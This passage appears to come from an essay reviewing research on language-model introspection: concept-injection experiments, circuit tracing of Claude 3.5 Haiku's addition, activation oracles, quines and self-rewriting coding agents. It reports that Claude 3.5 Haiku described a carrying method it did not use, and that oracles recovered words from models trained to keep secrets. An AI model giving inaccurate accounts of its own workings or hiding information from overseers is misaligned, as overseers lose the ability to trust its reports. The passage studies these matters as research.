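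Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says the mechanism could be shallow and specialised. The setting is unlike anything in models' training or ordinary use. He could verify only that the model detected an injection and named it correctly. Other details in the model's reports, such as the thought feeling "overly intense", may be made up. Anthropic says it has no evidence that current models introspect in the same way or to the same extent as humans.

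### Three quarters of the wrong guesses were "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the few dozen control trials. These percentages exclude incoherent replies, which were common after strong injections.

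Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Qwen also gives "apple" a 97% probability when simply asked to name a word. Its other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial information about the concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "toast" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When the models do name the right concept, it is because the injection makes them more likely to say that word.

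Two further experiments support this. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the name of the concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection improved less than naming at every layer, and there were still no false alarms. In the other, they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, and correct naming fell sharply. If the model had already identified the concept while reading the question, stopping the injection should have mattered less.

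Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, because the model does detect something but then makes up what it was. The comparison fits the model's wrong guesses well, but when the model guesses correctly, it is more like a person who learns what is on her mind by hearing what she says.

They also asked the altered model whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, it said yes about as often as it did about itself, so its reports at those layers are poor evidence of self-knowledge. The model may be responding to a real change inside it without recognising the change as its own, like a woman with ringing ears who says that a phone is ringing next door.

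At other layers, the model reported injections in itself more often than in another model, so Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on those. Even there, at one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and it answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still answered yes most often when asked about injections in itself, so a general tendency to answer yes explains only part of the result. But Lederman and Mahowald chose these settings because reports about the other model were rare there, so the higher rate of reports about itself does not carry over to other settings.

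### Changing the prompt instead

Singh and colleagues object that "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's experiment, so a model that detects only that its state is unusual would score as well as one that detects the alteration. To separate the two, they added trials in which, without injecting anything, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with, say, sushi and related everything to it.

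Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on ordinary control trials. Both also labelled many prompt-only trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then let the models choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no change. Llama did little better than chance and chose altered activations too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly chose no change. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern, then failed when given the three options. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in any condition.

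The two-option version is not a fair test of whether a model knows its own state. Telling a model that it is obsessed with sushi also changes its activations, and "injected thought" is a reasonable description of that if the only alternative is "no injected thought". The three-option version is fairer, but a model could recognise an altered prompt just by reading it. If it fails to, the reason may be that it handled the question badly, and not only that it lacked information about its activations.

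Knowing one's state is also different from knowing where it came from. A person may know that they have a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it in a shop or remembered it unprompted. Singh and colleagues accept this distinction. They conclude that the models' reports may respond to irregularity in general, and so do not establish that models monitor their activations. They do not conclude that the models cannot introspect.

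### Labels and scores

In the same paper, Singh and colleagues re-examined tests that ask a model to predict labels taken from its own activations. A classifier could predict the labels of Ji-An's group from the input alone. They also examined a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which gave models false claims, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured from the activations how strongly the model held its stored belief and the false one. The models could partly predict these measurements, which seemed to show that they monitored their own beliefs. But Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only the numbers representing two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign that the prompt contained a false claim, and these did as well as the models or better. Some facts may be easier to dislodge than others, perhaps because the names in them are rarer.

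Ji-An's group had also reported that models could control their activations. After seeing labelled example sentences, a model could write a new sentence whose activations matched a requested label. *In-Context Neurofeedback* objects that the model could do this just by writing a suitable sentence, such as one about helping a neighbour if the label corresponds to kindness.

To remove this shortcut, the study had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a classifier calculated a score out of 100 from the model's activations. The model saw the score and tried to raise it without being told what it measured. In some sessions the score rewarded, for example, positive sentiment, in others it rewarded negative sentiment, and in others it was random. This copies a procedure in which people try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing that its size depends on a particular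 pattern of their brain activity.

In the main sentiment experiment, the activations became more positive under all three scoring rules, so the feedback was not the main cause. Across all the tests, some differences between the rules were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and datasets. This is evidence against the models having reliable control over their internal states, but weaker evidence against their having access to them. The scores were noisy because the classifiers were right only 73.1% of the time on average, and a model might have information about its state without being able to learn from 50 scores how to change it.

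Lindsey had found that Claude models represent aquariums more strongly while copying a sentence when told to think about aquariums than when told not to. The two results are compatible because Lindsey told the models what to think about, whereas the neurofeedback models had to learn what their target was.

### How a change becomes a report

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens inside Gemma 3 27B between an injection and the model's answer of "yes". They broke the network's activity into features, patterns that respond to particular kinds of input, and altered these features to see what changed. Lindsey was one of the project's advisers, according to Macar and Yang's summary on LessWrong.

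They found two main groups of features. "Gate" features push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when there is no injection. A very large number of "evidence carriers" earlier in the network each respond to some kinds of change, and together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

When Macar and colleagues reset the most important gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injection values on trials without an injection, the model reported one up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had much less effect on how often the model named the concept when the researchers started its reply with "Yes", reducing the rate from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting an injection and naming the injected concept are largely separate.

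Some concept vectors may trigger detection partly because they happen to point towards "yes", but the mechanism is more complicated than that. Macar and colleagues subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the result in both directions. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both directions triggered detection 23.3% of the time. If a single "yes" direction explained everything, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection, because one would point towards "yes" and the other away from it.

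The ability to detect injections came from training meant for something else. Before its later training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues traced the change in OLMo, a model whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. OLMo could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one after fine-tuning on good replies, but it could after preference training, which makes the better of two replies relatively more likely. The subject of the replies made little difference, and training on the better replies alone did not produce the ability.

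Later training may also hide part of the ability. Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests, suspecting that training to refuse had also taught it to deny having thoughts. At a lower injection strength than before, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a trained set of numbers to the activations improved detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without false alarms. Lindsey's 20% is therefore a poor measure of how much information a model has, just as the 13% from the switched photographs was a poor measure of how much people have.

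In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of ten places in a text, or at none, and asked the model which place it was instead of asking a yes-or-no question. They scored only the first word of the answer, so the model could not use its own earlier output as evidence. Three models found the right place on average between 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. These figures are for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. False alarm rates varied widely. When the places were labelled with shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13.33% of trials without an alteration.

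Here too, one group of parts in the network controlled whether the model reported a change, and another controlled where it said the change was. When the researchers combined the first group's output from an injection at one place with the second group's output from an injection at another, the model usually named the second place. When they returned the first group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none", even though the second group still carried information about the place.

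### Information that is there before training

A model can only report a change that leaves a trace at the point where it answers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured this trace separately from the report. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B to identify that sentence. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activations at the end of the question.

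| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion words or pieces of words | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released model, before later fine-tuning | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time, so early in training the model was not using information that the classifier could read almost perfectly. The classifier reached 37.2% even on an untrained network with random weights. In a separate test, such networks still carried some information about the altered sentence after 256 more words or word pieces, although the text never asked about it.

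This separates two parts of self-knowledge that Hubinger and Maxwell had argued about together. The information doesn't have to be learned, because the network is designed so that each layer passes changes on to later ones, but the ability to report it has to develop in training. That ability is also limited. When Rubin and colleagues altered a slightly later layer, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

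The released model in this study had not gone through preference training, which Macar and colleagues found necessary for detection. The results probably differ because the tasks were different. A model asked which sentence changed can assume that one did, so it doesn't need to answer "no" by default to avoid false alarms.

### An alarm and a self-description

Singh and colleagues argue that even a report based on private information may not be introspection in a strong sense. They imagine a program whose only rule is to print "my activations were altered" when the activations exceed a certain size. The program might detect injections very reliably, but, like a smoke alarm with a recorded message, it would not represent the internal state it reports as its own.

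They contrast this with programs that can obtain a description of the values they are using and act on it. An ordinary program might hold the number 40 and add 2 to it. The other kind can also register that it is holding a number, which number it is, and where it is stored. This is second-order representation, a state that represents another of the system's states. Taking another state as input is not enough, because every layer of a network does that.

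An accurate report is not enough to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues suggest three signs, none conclusive, that a feature represents "my processing is abnormal". The feature should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the system should use it, for instance to make answers more cautious. And it should follow the abnormality itself rather than an accompanying cue, such as unusually large activations.

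On the last of these, the evidence does not fit the crudest alarm. Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, and the models located them less often than they would have by guessing. Macar and colleagues also ruled out vector size as an explanation. The very large number of evidence carriers is some evidence of the first sign, since they respond to many kinds of change and act on the same few gates. But many separate detectors with a shared output can still form an alarm.

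The second sign has the least evidence. The model that accepted "bread" as intentional used its earlier activations to answer a question, but it may only have checked whether the word fit those activations. None of these experiments shows a model using a detected abnormality to do its ordinary work better.

Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. They argue that, by Lindsey's criteria, detecting a change inside oneself counts as introspective access if the change caused the report, did so internally and was not simply translated into an answer. Geiping thinks that telling a second-order circuit from a parallel one is as difficult as the original question about introspection, so his own tests do not require any particular pathway.

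Zou and colleagues are right about introspection in the sense used here. When a model reports injections in itself more often than in another model, and rarely reports them when there are none, it has information that a reader of the conversation lacks. This is more than imitation of people who talk about their thoughts. But Singh and colleagues are right that the results so far can be explained without assuming that the model represents its states as its own. The evidence therefore supports more than sensitivity to anomalies but less than knowledge of one's own mind. Some models can report that their processing is unusual, but they identify what is unusual about it mainly from their inclination to say a particular word.

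This falls well short of Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism, which would copy a belief's content correctly and label it as the thinker's own. It is more like how a woman with a fever can tell something is wrong before anyone around her can, though she does not know which infection she has and a thermometer would be more accurate. But unlike the altered models at many layers, she would not be just as ready to report the fever in somebody else.

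## A language model asked how it adds two numbers

Concept injection tests whether a model can report a change that researchers have made to its activations, but researchers can also ask a model to describe its ordinary work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method and it gives the right answer, but when the researchers traced the model's computation, they found that it had used a different method.

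### Two paths to 95

The model worked out the rough size of the answer and its last digit in parallel. On the path for size, features for numbers in roughly the right range activated a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activated a feature for sums near 92. The path for the last digit was exact. A feature for numbers ending in 9 activated one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare this step to looking up an entry in a table, because the model, like many people, has memorised the sums of single digits.

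The model needs both paths together to get the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the one closest to 92 is 95. A rough estimate can therefore be off by as much as 4 in either direction and still pick out the right number.

The model's sum was correct, but its explanation was only partly right. Both methods use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The school method gets the 9 in 95 by adding 3, 5 and the carried 1, while the traced method gets it from the estimate and has no carrying step.

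### How far to trust the tracing

The individual units of a network are hard to interpret because each one usually takes part in many unrelated jobs. To get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a replacement for part of each layer. It is built from features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of them respond to something a person can recognise. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

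For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard those that contribute little. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full set explains. To work out what a feature does when the model adds, they look at its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. If it depends only on the last digits, for example, its activity repeats every ten numbers.

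The replacement is an imperfect copy. In a small test model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of a set of prompts that excluded easy ones. When studying a single prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction that makes the two match exactly. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the replacement may still reach the answer in a different way. The method also takes as given how the original model moves information between parts of the text, so it shows what information moved but not why.

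The researchers therefore treat a traced path as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. They found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year volume 36 appeared. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label describes, and that the model also uses it outside explicit sums.

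Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even their published successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore also do something like carrying that the method did not detect. Its explanation would still be seriously incomplete, because it leaves out the estimate.

### Learning to add and learning to explain

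Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add because training adjusted its weights to make correct answers more likely, regardless of the method. It learned to explain addition by predicting text in which people explain it. Those people mostly learned to carry digits, so describing that method is a good way to predict what they would write. Training to predict text does not compare a model's explanations with its own arithmetic.

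This also limits Hubinger's argument from simplicity, which applies only if a network needs a self-model to predict its training data. To predict text about addition, the network needs a description of how people add, and a description of its own method would lead it to predict the wrong words.

People also learn skills without learning to describe them. A woman who can catch a high ball has learned through practice when to run and how fast, but she may be unable to state the rule she follows. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a fluent answer, but it described a valid method that the model hadn't used. The woman would be doing the same if she took a physics course and then said she had calculated where the ball would land from its speed and angle. The shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings made a similar mistake.

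By Ericsson and Simon's rule, someone who adds 36 and 59 in her head can report the steps she attends to, but when asked how she got 15 from 6 and 9, she can only say that she knows it. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced 95 without writing any steps, so its whole calculation may be more like recalling that 6 and 9 make 15 than like adding in columns.

But one reply is weak evidence of what a model could report. The researchers asked for a brief explanation, and people who ask how to get 95 often want a method they can check, so the model may have justified its answer instead of trying to describe its computation. Researchers could describe both methods and ask the model which one it used, although newer models may have read about this example in training.

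### What a model can put into words

A model can report its method only if it can put the relevant internal states into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in several Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated which change to a layer's activations would, on average across a thousand texts, make the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. Each of these changes is a direction in the activations, like a concept vector. Typically only about 25 such directions are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

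These directions strongly affect what a model reports. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. It was about to say "soccer", but when the researchers swapped the soccer and rugby directions, it said "rugby". They also split concept vectors into a part made of these word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, although it contained about 93% of the vector's variation.

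A model can also use information that is not in this reportable form. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of roughly equal length, it breaks its own lines in about the right place, so it must have some measure of their length. But no number words appear among the active directions as it writes. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words did appear, and the model answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

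This makes the addition case less surprising, since a model can evidently do a task well using information that it does not readily report. It also shows that a model can sometimes put such information into words when asked. But the model was reporting a length, which it could do without any information about how it had measured that length.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. The directions for 21, 42 and 49 ranked highest in that order as the calculation passed through the layers, so the model had its intermediate results in a form it could put into words. Those results do not show how it added 4 and 17, because carrying and estimating would both give 21.

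A model may be unable to put the two paths to 95 into words, but these experiments do not settle whether it can. Swapping number words changed the model's answers much less reliably than swapping country names. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the reportable directions, or that the directions for number words may not match how it represents numbers. Their method can also miss concepts that have no single-word name, such as "a sum ending in 5".

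Suppressing the most active word directions made Sonnet 4.5 much worse at maths problems it had to answer immediately, but had less effect when the model could write out the steps. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps then hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep internally. A model that later describes those steps is describing part of the process it actually used, although anyone else could read them too.

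### Training a model to describe its own computation

Since ordinary training does not compare a model's explanations with its computation, researchers have tried adding training that does. *Position* (2026) reviews this work and distinguishes explanations of why two similar cases differ from explanations of what many cases have in common. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds. They took the correct answers from experiments on a model and its activations, then fine-tuned a copy of that model, and other models, to give those answers.

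In the first task, the model being trained received a direction from the activations and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. If the direction responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The table gives scores for explaining Llama-3.1-8B. The first column rates, out of 100, how well descriptions of new features matched reference descriptions. The second column covers whole activations, which the models had not trained on, and gives the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the activity predicted from the description and the actual activity.

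| Model giving the explanation | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations matched first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

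The second task tested knowledge of what causes Qwen3-8B's answers. For example, Qwen might complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers copied some activations from "Rome is the capital of" into that computation and asked whether this would change the answer, and to what. Qwen was exactly right about itself 5.0% of the time before training and 64.0% after. Llama-3.1-8B, with equivalent training, was right about Qwen 54.1% of the time.

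In the third task, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The question was how its answer would change without the hint. Qwen's accuracy about itself rose from 8.9% to 83.4% with training, and Llama reached 58.1%. Before training, Qwen said the hint had mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the hint mattered in about half.

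So training can greatly improve a model's account of what influences its answers, but these tasks are easier than explaining an algorithm. In the third task, for example, a model could work out what it would answer without the hint and compare the two answers, much as the models in Binder's study may have simulated themselves. Li and colleagues also kept the model under study fixed and trained only the copy that explained it, so the copy describes the model as it was before this training.

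### Reading one's own format

Li and colleagues take the results as evidence of privileged access, because a model generally explained itself better than a different model explained it. But as in the self-prediction studies, the advantage may come only from similarity rather than privileged access, because the model uses the same format as the activations it has to explain.

The table supports this objection. Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B about as well as that model explained itself. Llama-3.1-70B, though much larger, did badly when it had to learn during the task how to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format, and much better when the researchers trained the translation beforehand. Li and colleagues conclude that similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one can explain the other. In the capitals and hints tasks, they compared Qwen only with Llama,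 so a shared format could explain Qwen's advantage there too.

The shared format still helps a model learn to explain itself from little data. With only 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores for explaining itself, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its own final scores. A developer who wants explanations without much training data therefore has good reason to train a model to explain itself. But on the feature task, a closely related model with the same evidence did just as well, so this is not privileged access.

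### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer a wider range of questions about activations. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of a language model that receives activations from the original, or from another version of it, along with a question in ordinary language. In about a million training examples, it had to identify the instructions a model had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive, or give the words just before or after the activations.

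The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets, although the oracles had never trained on activations from such models. In one game, a model gave hints about a word such as "moon" without saying it. The oracle identified the word from the model's activations 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of analysing the model's internals. Another model followed coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle was right about these 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

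A model's failure to say something therefore doesn't prove that it lacks the information. But the oracles are unreliable too. Karvonen and colleagues say the oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, without learning anything else about the model's state. This is less of a concern for the secret words, because they did not appear in the text.

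An oracle given activations from the middle of the calculation 36 + 59 might identify the sum's last digit as 5. Describing the method would also require knowing how this result and others depend on one another. The oracles were trained to answer questions about what activations contain, not about how the model computes with them. The researcher also chooses the activations and supplies them to the oracle, so the oracle is more like a patient who has learned to read her own brain scans than like someone introspecting.

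Researchers could extend this training to algorithms by giving a model traced descriptions of many calculations and then asking how it adds. If its answer included an estimate and a last digit, the training might only have replaced the school explanation with a more accurate stock answer. Singh and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models from their injection tests for a similar reason. Fine-tuning may add a mechanism for one task without revealing a general ability.

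A better test would alter the calculation, for example by shifting the estimate from 92 to 72 and leaving the last digit alone. If the tracing is right, the model should then answer 75. Researchers could next ask what estimate it had used. Its reply would be about 92 if it worked out a new estimate from the question, and about 72 if its report depended on the calculation that produced its answer.

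## Systems given their own code to read

The program and weights that a model uses to add are stored in files. Reading those files is a more direct way to find out how the model adds than asking it, and the model could read them itself. No person can do this with her own brain, so machines might gain a kind of self-knowledge that people lack, knowledge of their own mechanism. How much a machine learns depends on what the files contain and what it can work out from them.

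### A program that prints itself

A program can have its own text without opening any file. This line of Python prints an exact copy of itself:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half stores a template for the whole program under the name `s`. The template has a gap, marked `%r`, where its own text belongs. The second half fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, turning the doubled `%%` into a single `%`. So the program uses the same text twice, once as the template and once to fill the gap.

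The same trick works in English, as in this instruction: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows it writes out the instruction itself.

A program can print its own full text by storing part of it and rebuilding the rest. If it stored the whole text, it would have to be longer than itself. Programmers call such a program a quine, a name that Douglas Hofstadter coined in 1979 after the philosopher W. V. Quine. They count it as cheating if the program reads its own file.

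A quine has access to its own text only because a programmer arranged it. This is consistent with Maxwell's claim that a system does not come to understand its own code just by running it.

### Any program can have its own description

Stephen Kleene proved in his 1938 recursion theorem that if a program can do something with the text of any program it is given, then some program does the same thing with its own text. For example, a programmer can write a program that counts the letters in its own text.

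Let Q be a procedure that takes a program's text and a further input *x*. For example, Q might count how often the letter *x* occurs in the text. The proof constructs a program E that applies Q to E's own text and *x*.

1. Write a routine called *fix*. Given the text of any program *p* that takes two inputs, *fix* produces a new program that takes only one. The new program runs *p*, with *p*'s own text as the first input.
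2. Write a program R that takes a text *p* and an input *x*. R works out *fix*(*p*) and then carries out Q on *fix*(*p*) and *x*.
3. Let E be *fix*(R).

When E receives *x*, it runs R with R's own text as the first input. R then works out *fix*(R), which is E, and carries out Q on E and *x*. Therefore

E(*x*) = Q(E, *x*).

The program uses one text twice, as the quine does. E stores a copy of R and rebuilds its own full text from that copy, so it doesn't need to contain an endless series of nested copies of itself.

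The theorem holds for every general-purpose programming language, so a little extra code can give a program a complete description of its own mechanism.

### What the text leaves open

A complete description of a program can leave simple questions about it unanswered. For example, a program could try all positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, and stop if it finds that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. A student could write it in ten lines and understand every line, but to know whether it ever stops, she would need to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Pierre de Fermat stated the theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles found the first proof in the 1990s, which shows that the program never stops. Giving the program its own code to read would not have brought it any closer to that answer.

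In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no program can correctly tell, in every case, which ones do. His theorem applies to what programs do, such as whether they ever print anything, and not to what their text looks like, such as whether it contains the word "print".

Kleene's theorem gives a quick proof for the printing example. Suppose a program called Judge can read any program and always answer correctly when asked whether it will ever print anything. Someone can then write a program called Contrary, which obtains its own text, gives it to Judge and does the opposite of Judge's answer. If Judge answers "yes", Contrary stops without printing. If Judge answers "no", Contrary prints "hello". Judge is wrong either way, so nobody can write a Judge that is always right.

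Programmers understand many particular programs despite Rice's theorem, and the theorem does not make a program's own code harder for it to interpret than another program's. Strictly, the theorem applies only to programs that might run for ever, whereas a language model computes each next word in a fixed number of steps. Anyone who can run the model can therefore find out what it would write next, but nobody can run it on every possible input. To learn how it behaves in general, a model with its own code would have to analyse the code or run it and observe the results, as an outsider would.

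A system that rewrites its own code still has this limit. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, an ordinary program with the same resources could simulate an agent that edits itself, even one that edits the part that proposes the edits.

### Access to a program while it runs

A quine has its own text but no information about what it is doing at a given moment. In his 1982 doctoral dissertation at MIT, Brian Cantwell Smith described a programming language, 3-Lisp, that lets a program get this information too. Smith started with the interpreter, the program that carries out another program's instructions. An interpreter keeps track of which expression it is working on, the variables' values and what it must do next. These records determine what the program does, but the program normally can't read them.

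In 3-Lisp, a programmer can write reflective procedures, which run as if they were part of the interpreter and receive its records as ordinary data. Partway through a calculation, such a procedure could read the value of *x*, change it from 40 to 41 and let the calculation continue. Smith required that the records always match the running program and that changing them changes what the program does. The interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program with its own interpreter, and so on without end, but in practice the computer creates the higher levels only when a program needs them.

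The records in 3-Lisp describe a process as it happens, whereas a quine's text describes its mechanism. A program that reads these records has the kind of second-order representation that Singh and colleagues contrast with a mere alarm. Running on an interpreter does not give a program this access, so Smith had to design it. Nor does access bring understanding, since a reflective procedure analyses the records only as well as its programmer has written it to. 3-Lisp can compute only what an ordinary language can.

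Some recent AI agents have similar access. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent modifies itself by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while it runs.

### What counts as a network's code

Unlike a quine's text, a trained network's source code does not completely determine what the program does. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The network stores what it learns in millions of weights. Researchers understand the code well enough to teach it and can inspect every weight and activation, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

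Their explanation is that some skills cannot be compressed into a short description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. Recognising objects is also hard to summarise, because it depends on many arbitrary facts. Adults know, for example, that balloons can be rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which they could not have derived from any general principle. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks for one standard image test below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

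A language model that read its own source code would therefore learn how its developers designed and trained it, but not why it associates Paris with France. It also could not learn from the code how it differs from a model trained with the same code on different texts. Similarly, a woman could not find out why she took her job by reading about how brains develop.

The weights contain what the model has learned, but no one can read it from them directly. Even the tools that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers reveal only some of it.

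Many AI systems also have a third kind of code, which developers call scaffolding. This is an ordinary program around the model that gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Programmers can read it, just as they can read the training code.

### What Hofstadter and Yudkowsky expected

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that a thinking program might not be able to add quickly, even though the computer running it can, but that it could use a pocket calculator as a person does. He observed that people's neurons also perform elaborate calculations, yet people can't use their neurons directly to total a grocery bill. He expected a program's thoughts to be similarly far removed from its circuits. The program might think of the number two as a concept with many associations, not as a pattern of electrical signals.

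This guess has held up well. The chips that run a large language model perform billions of multiplications and additions for each word it writes, but the model can't use these operations directly to add 36 and 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead combined a rough estimate with a memorised last digit. Many models can now write a short program to do a sum, run it and read the result. This makes them very fast at long calculations, but they use the computer much as a person uses a calculator.

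In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and rewrite itself, with each improvement helping it make the next. He suggested that it could have a dedicated sense for code, much as people have a visual system. It might then directly notice patterns in a program that a human programmer has to work out.

The two expectations are compatible. Hofstadter was guessing that a thinking program would lack access to its own workings unless someone provided it, while Yudkowsky was describing a system whose designers had deliberately provided it. But the idea of a seed AI is hard to apply to current systems, because most of their abilities are in their weights. A system might be able to rewrite its scaffolding or training code very well and still understand little about how it thinks.

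### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice. For example, a new tool might help an agent built on one model but confuse an agent built on another. Their system tests each change instead of trying to prove that it will help.

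The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a language model with scaffolding that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chooses an agent from an archive. The agent studies the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own Python code. The new version attempts 10 tasks and, if it does well enough, 50 more. The archive keeps every version that can still edit code, so a later round can start from an earlier version.

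After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents had learned, for instance, to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

These agents read and rewrote only their scaffolding. The model's weights stayed the same, and Zhang and colleagues left changes to the training code for future work. Reading their code gave the agents ideas for changes, but they had to run the new version to find out whether a change helped.

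The agents seem to have had no advantage in reading their own code. They opened their own files with the same tools they used on other code. In the Polyglot experiment, the agents that did the editing ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while those that took the tests ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. The success rate still more than doubled, even though one model was rewriting scaffolding for another.

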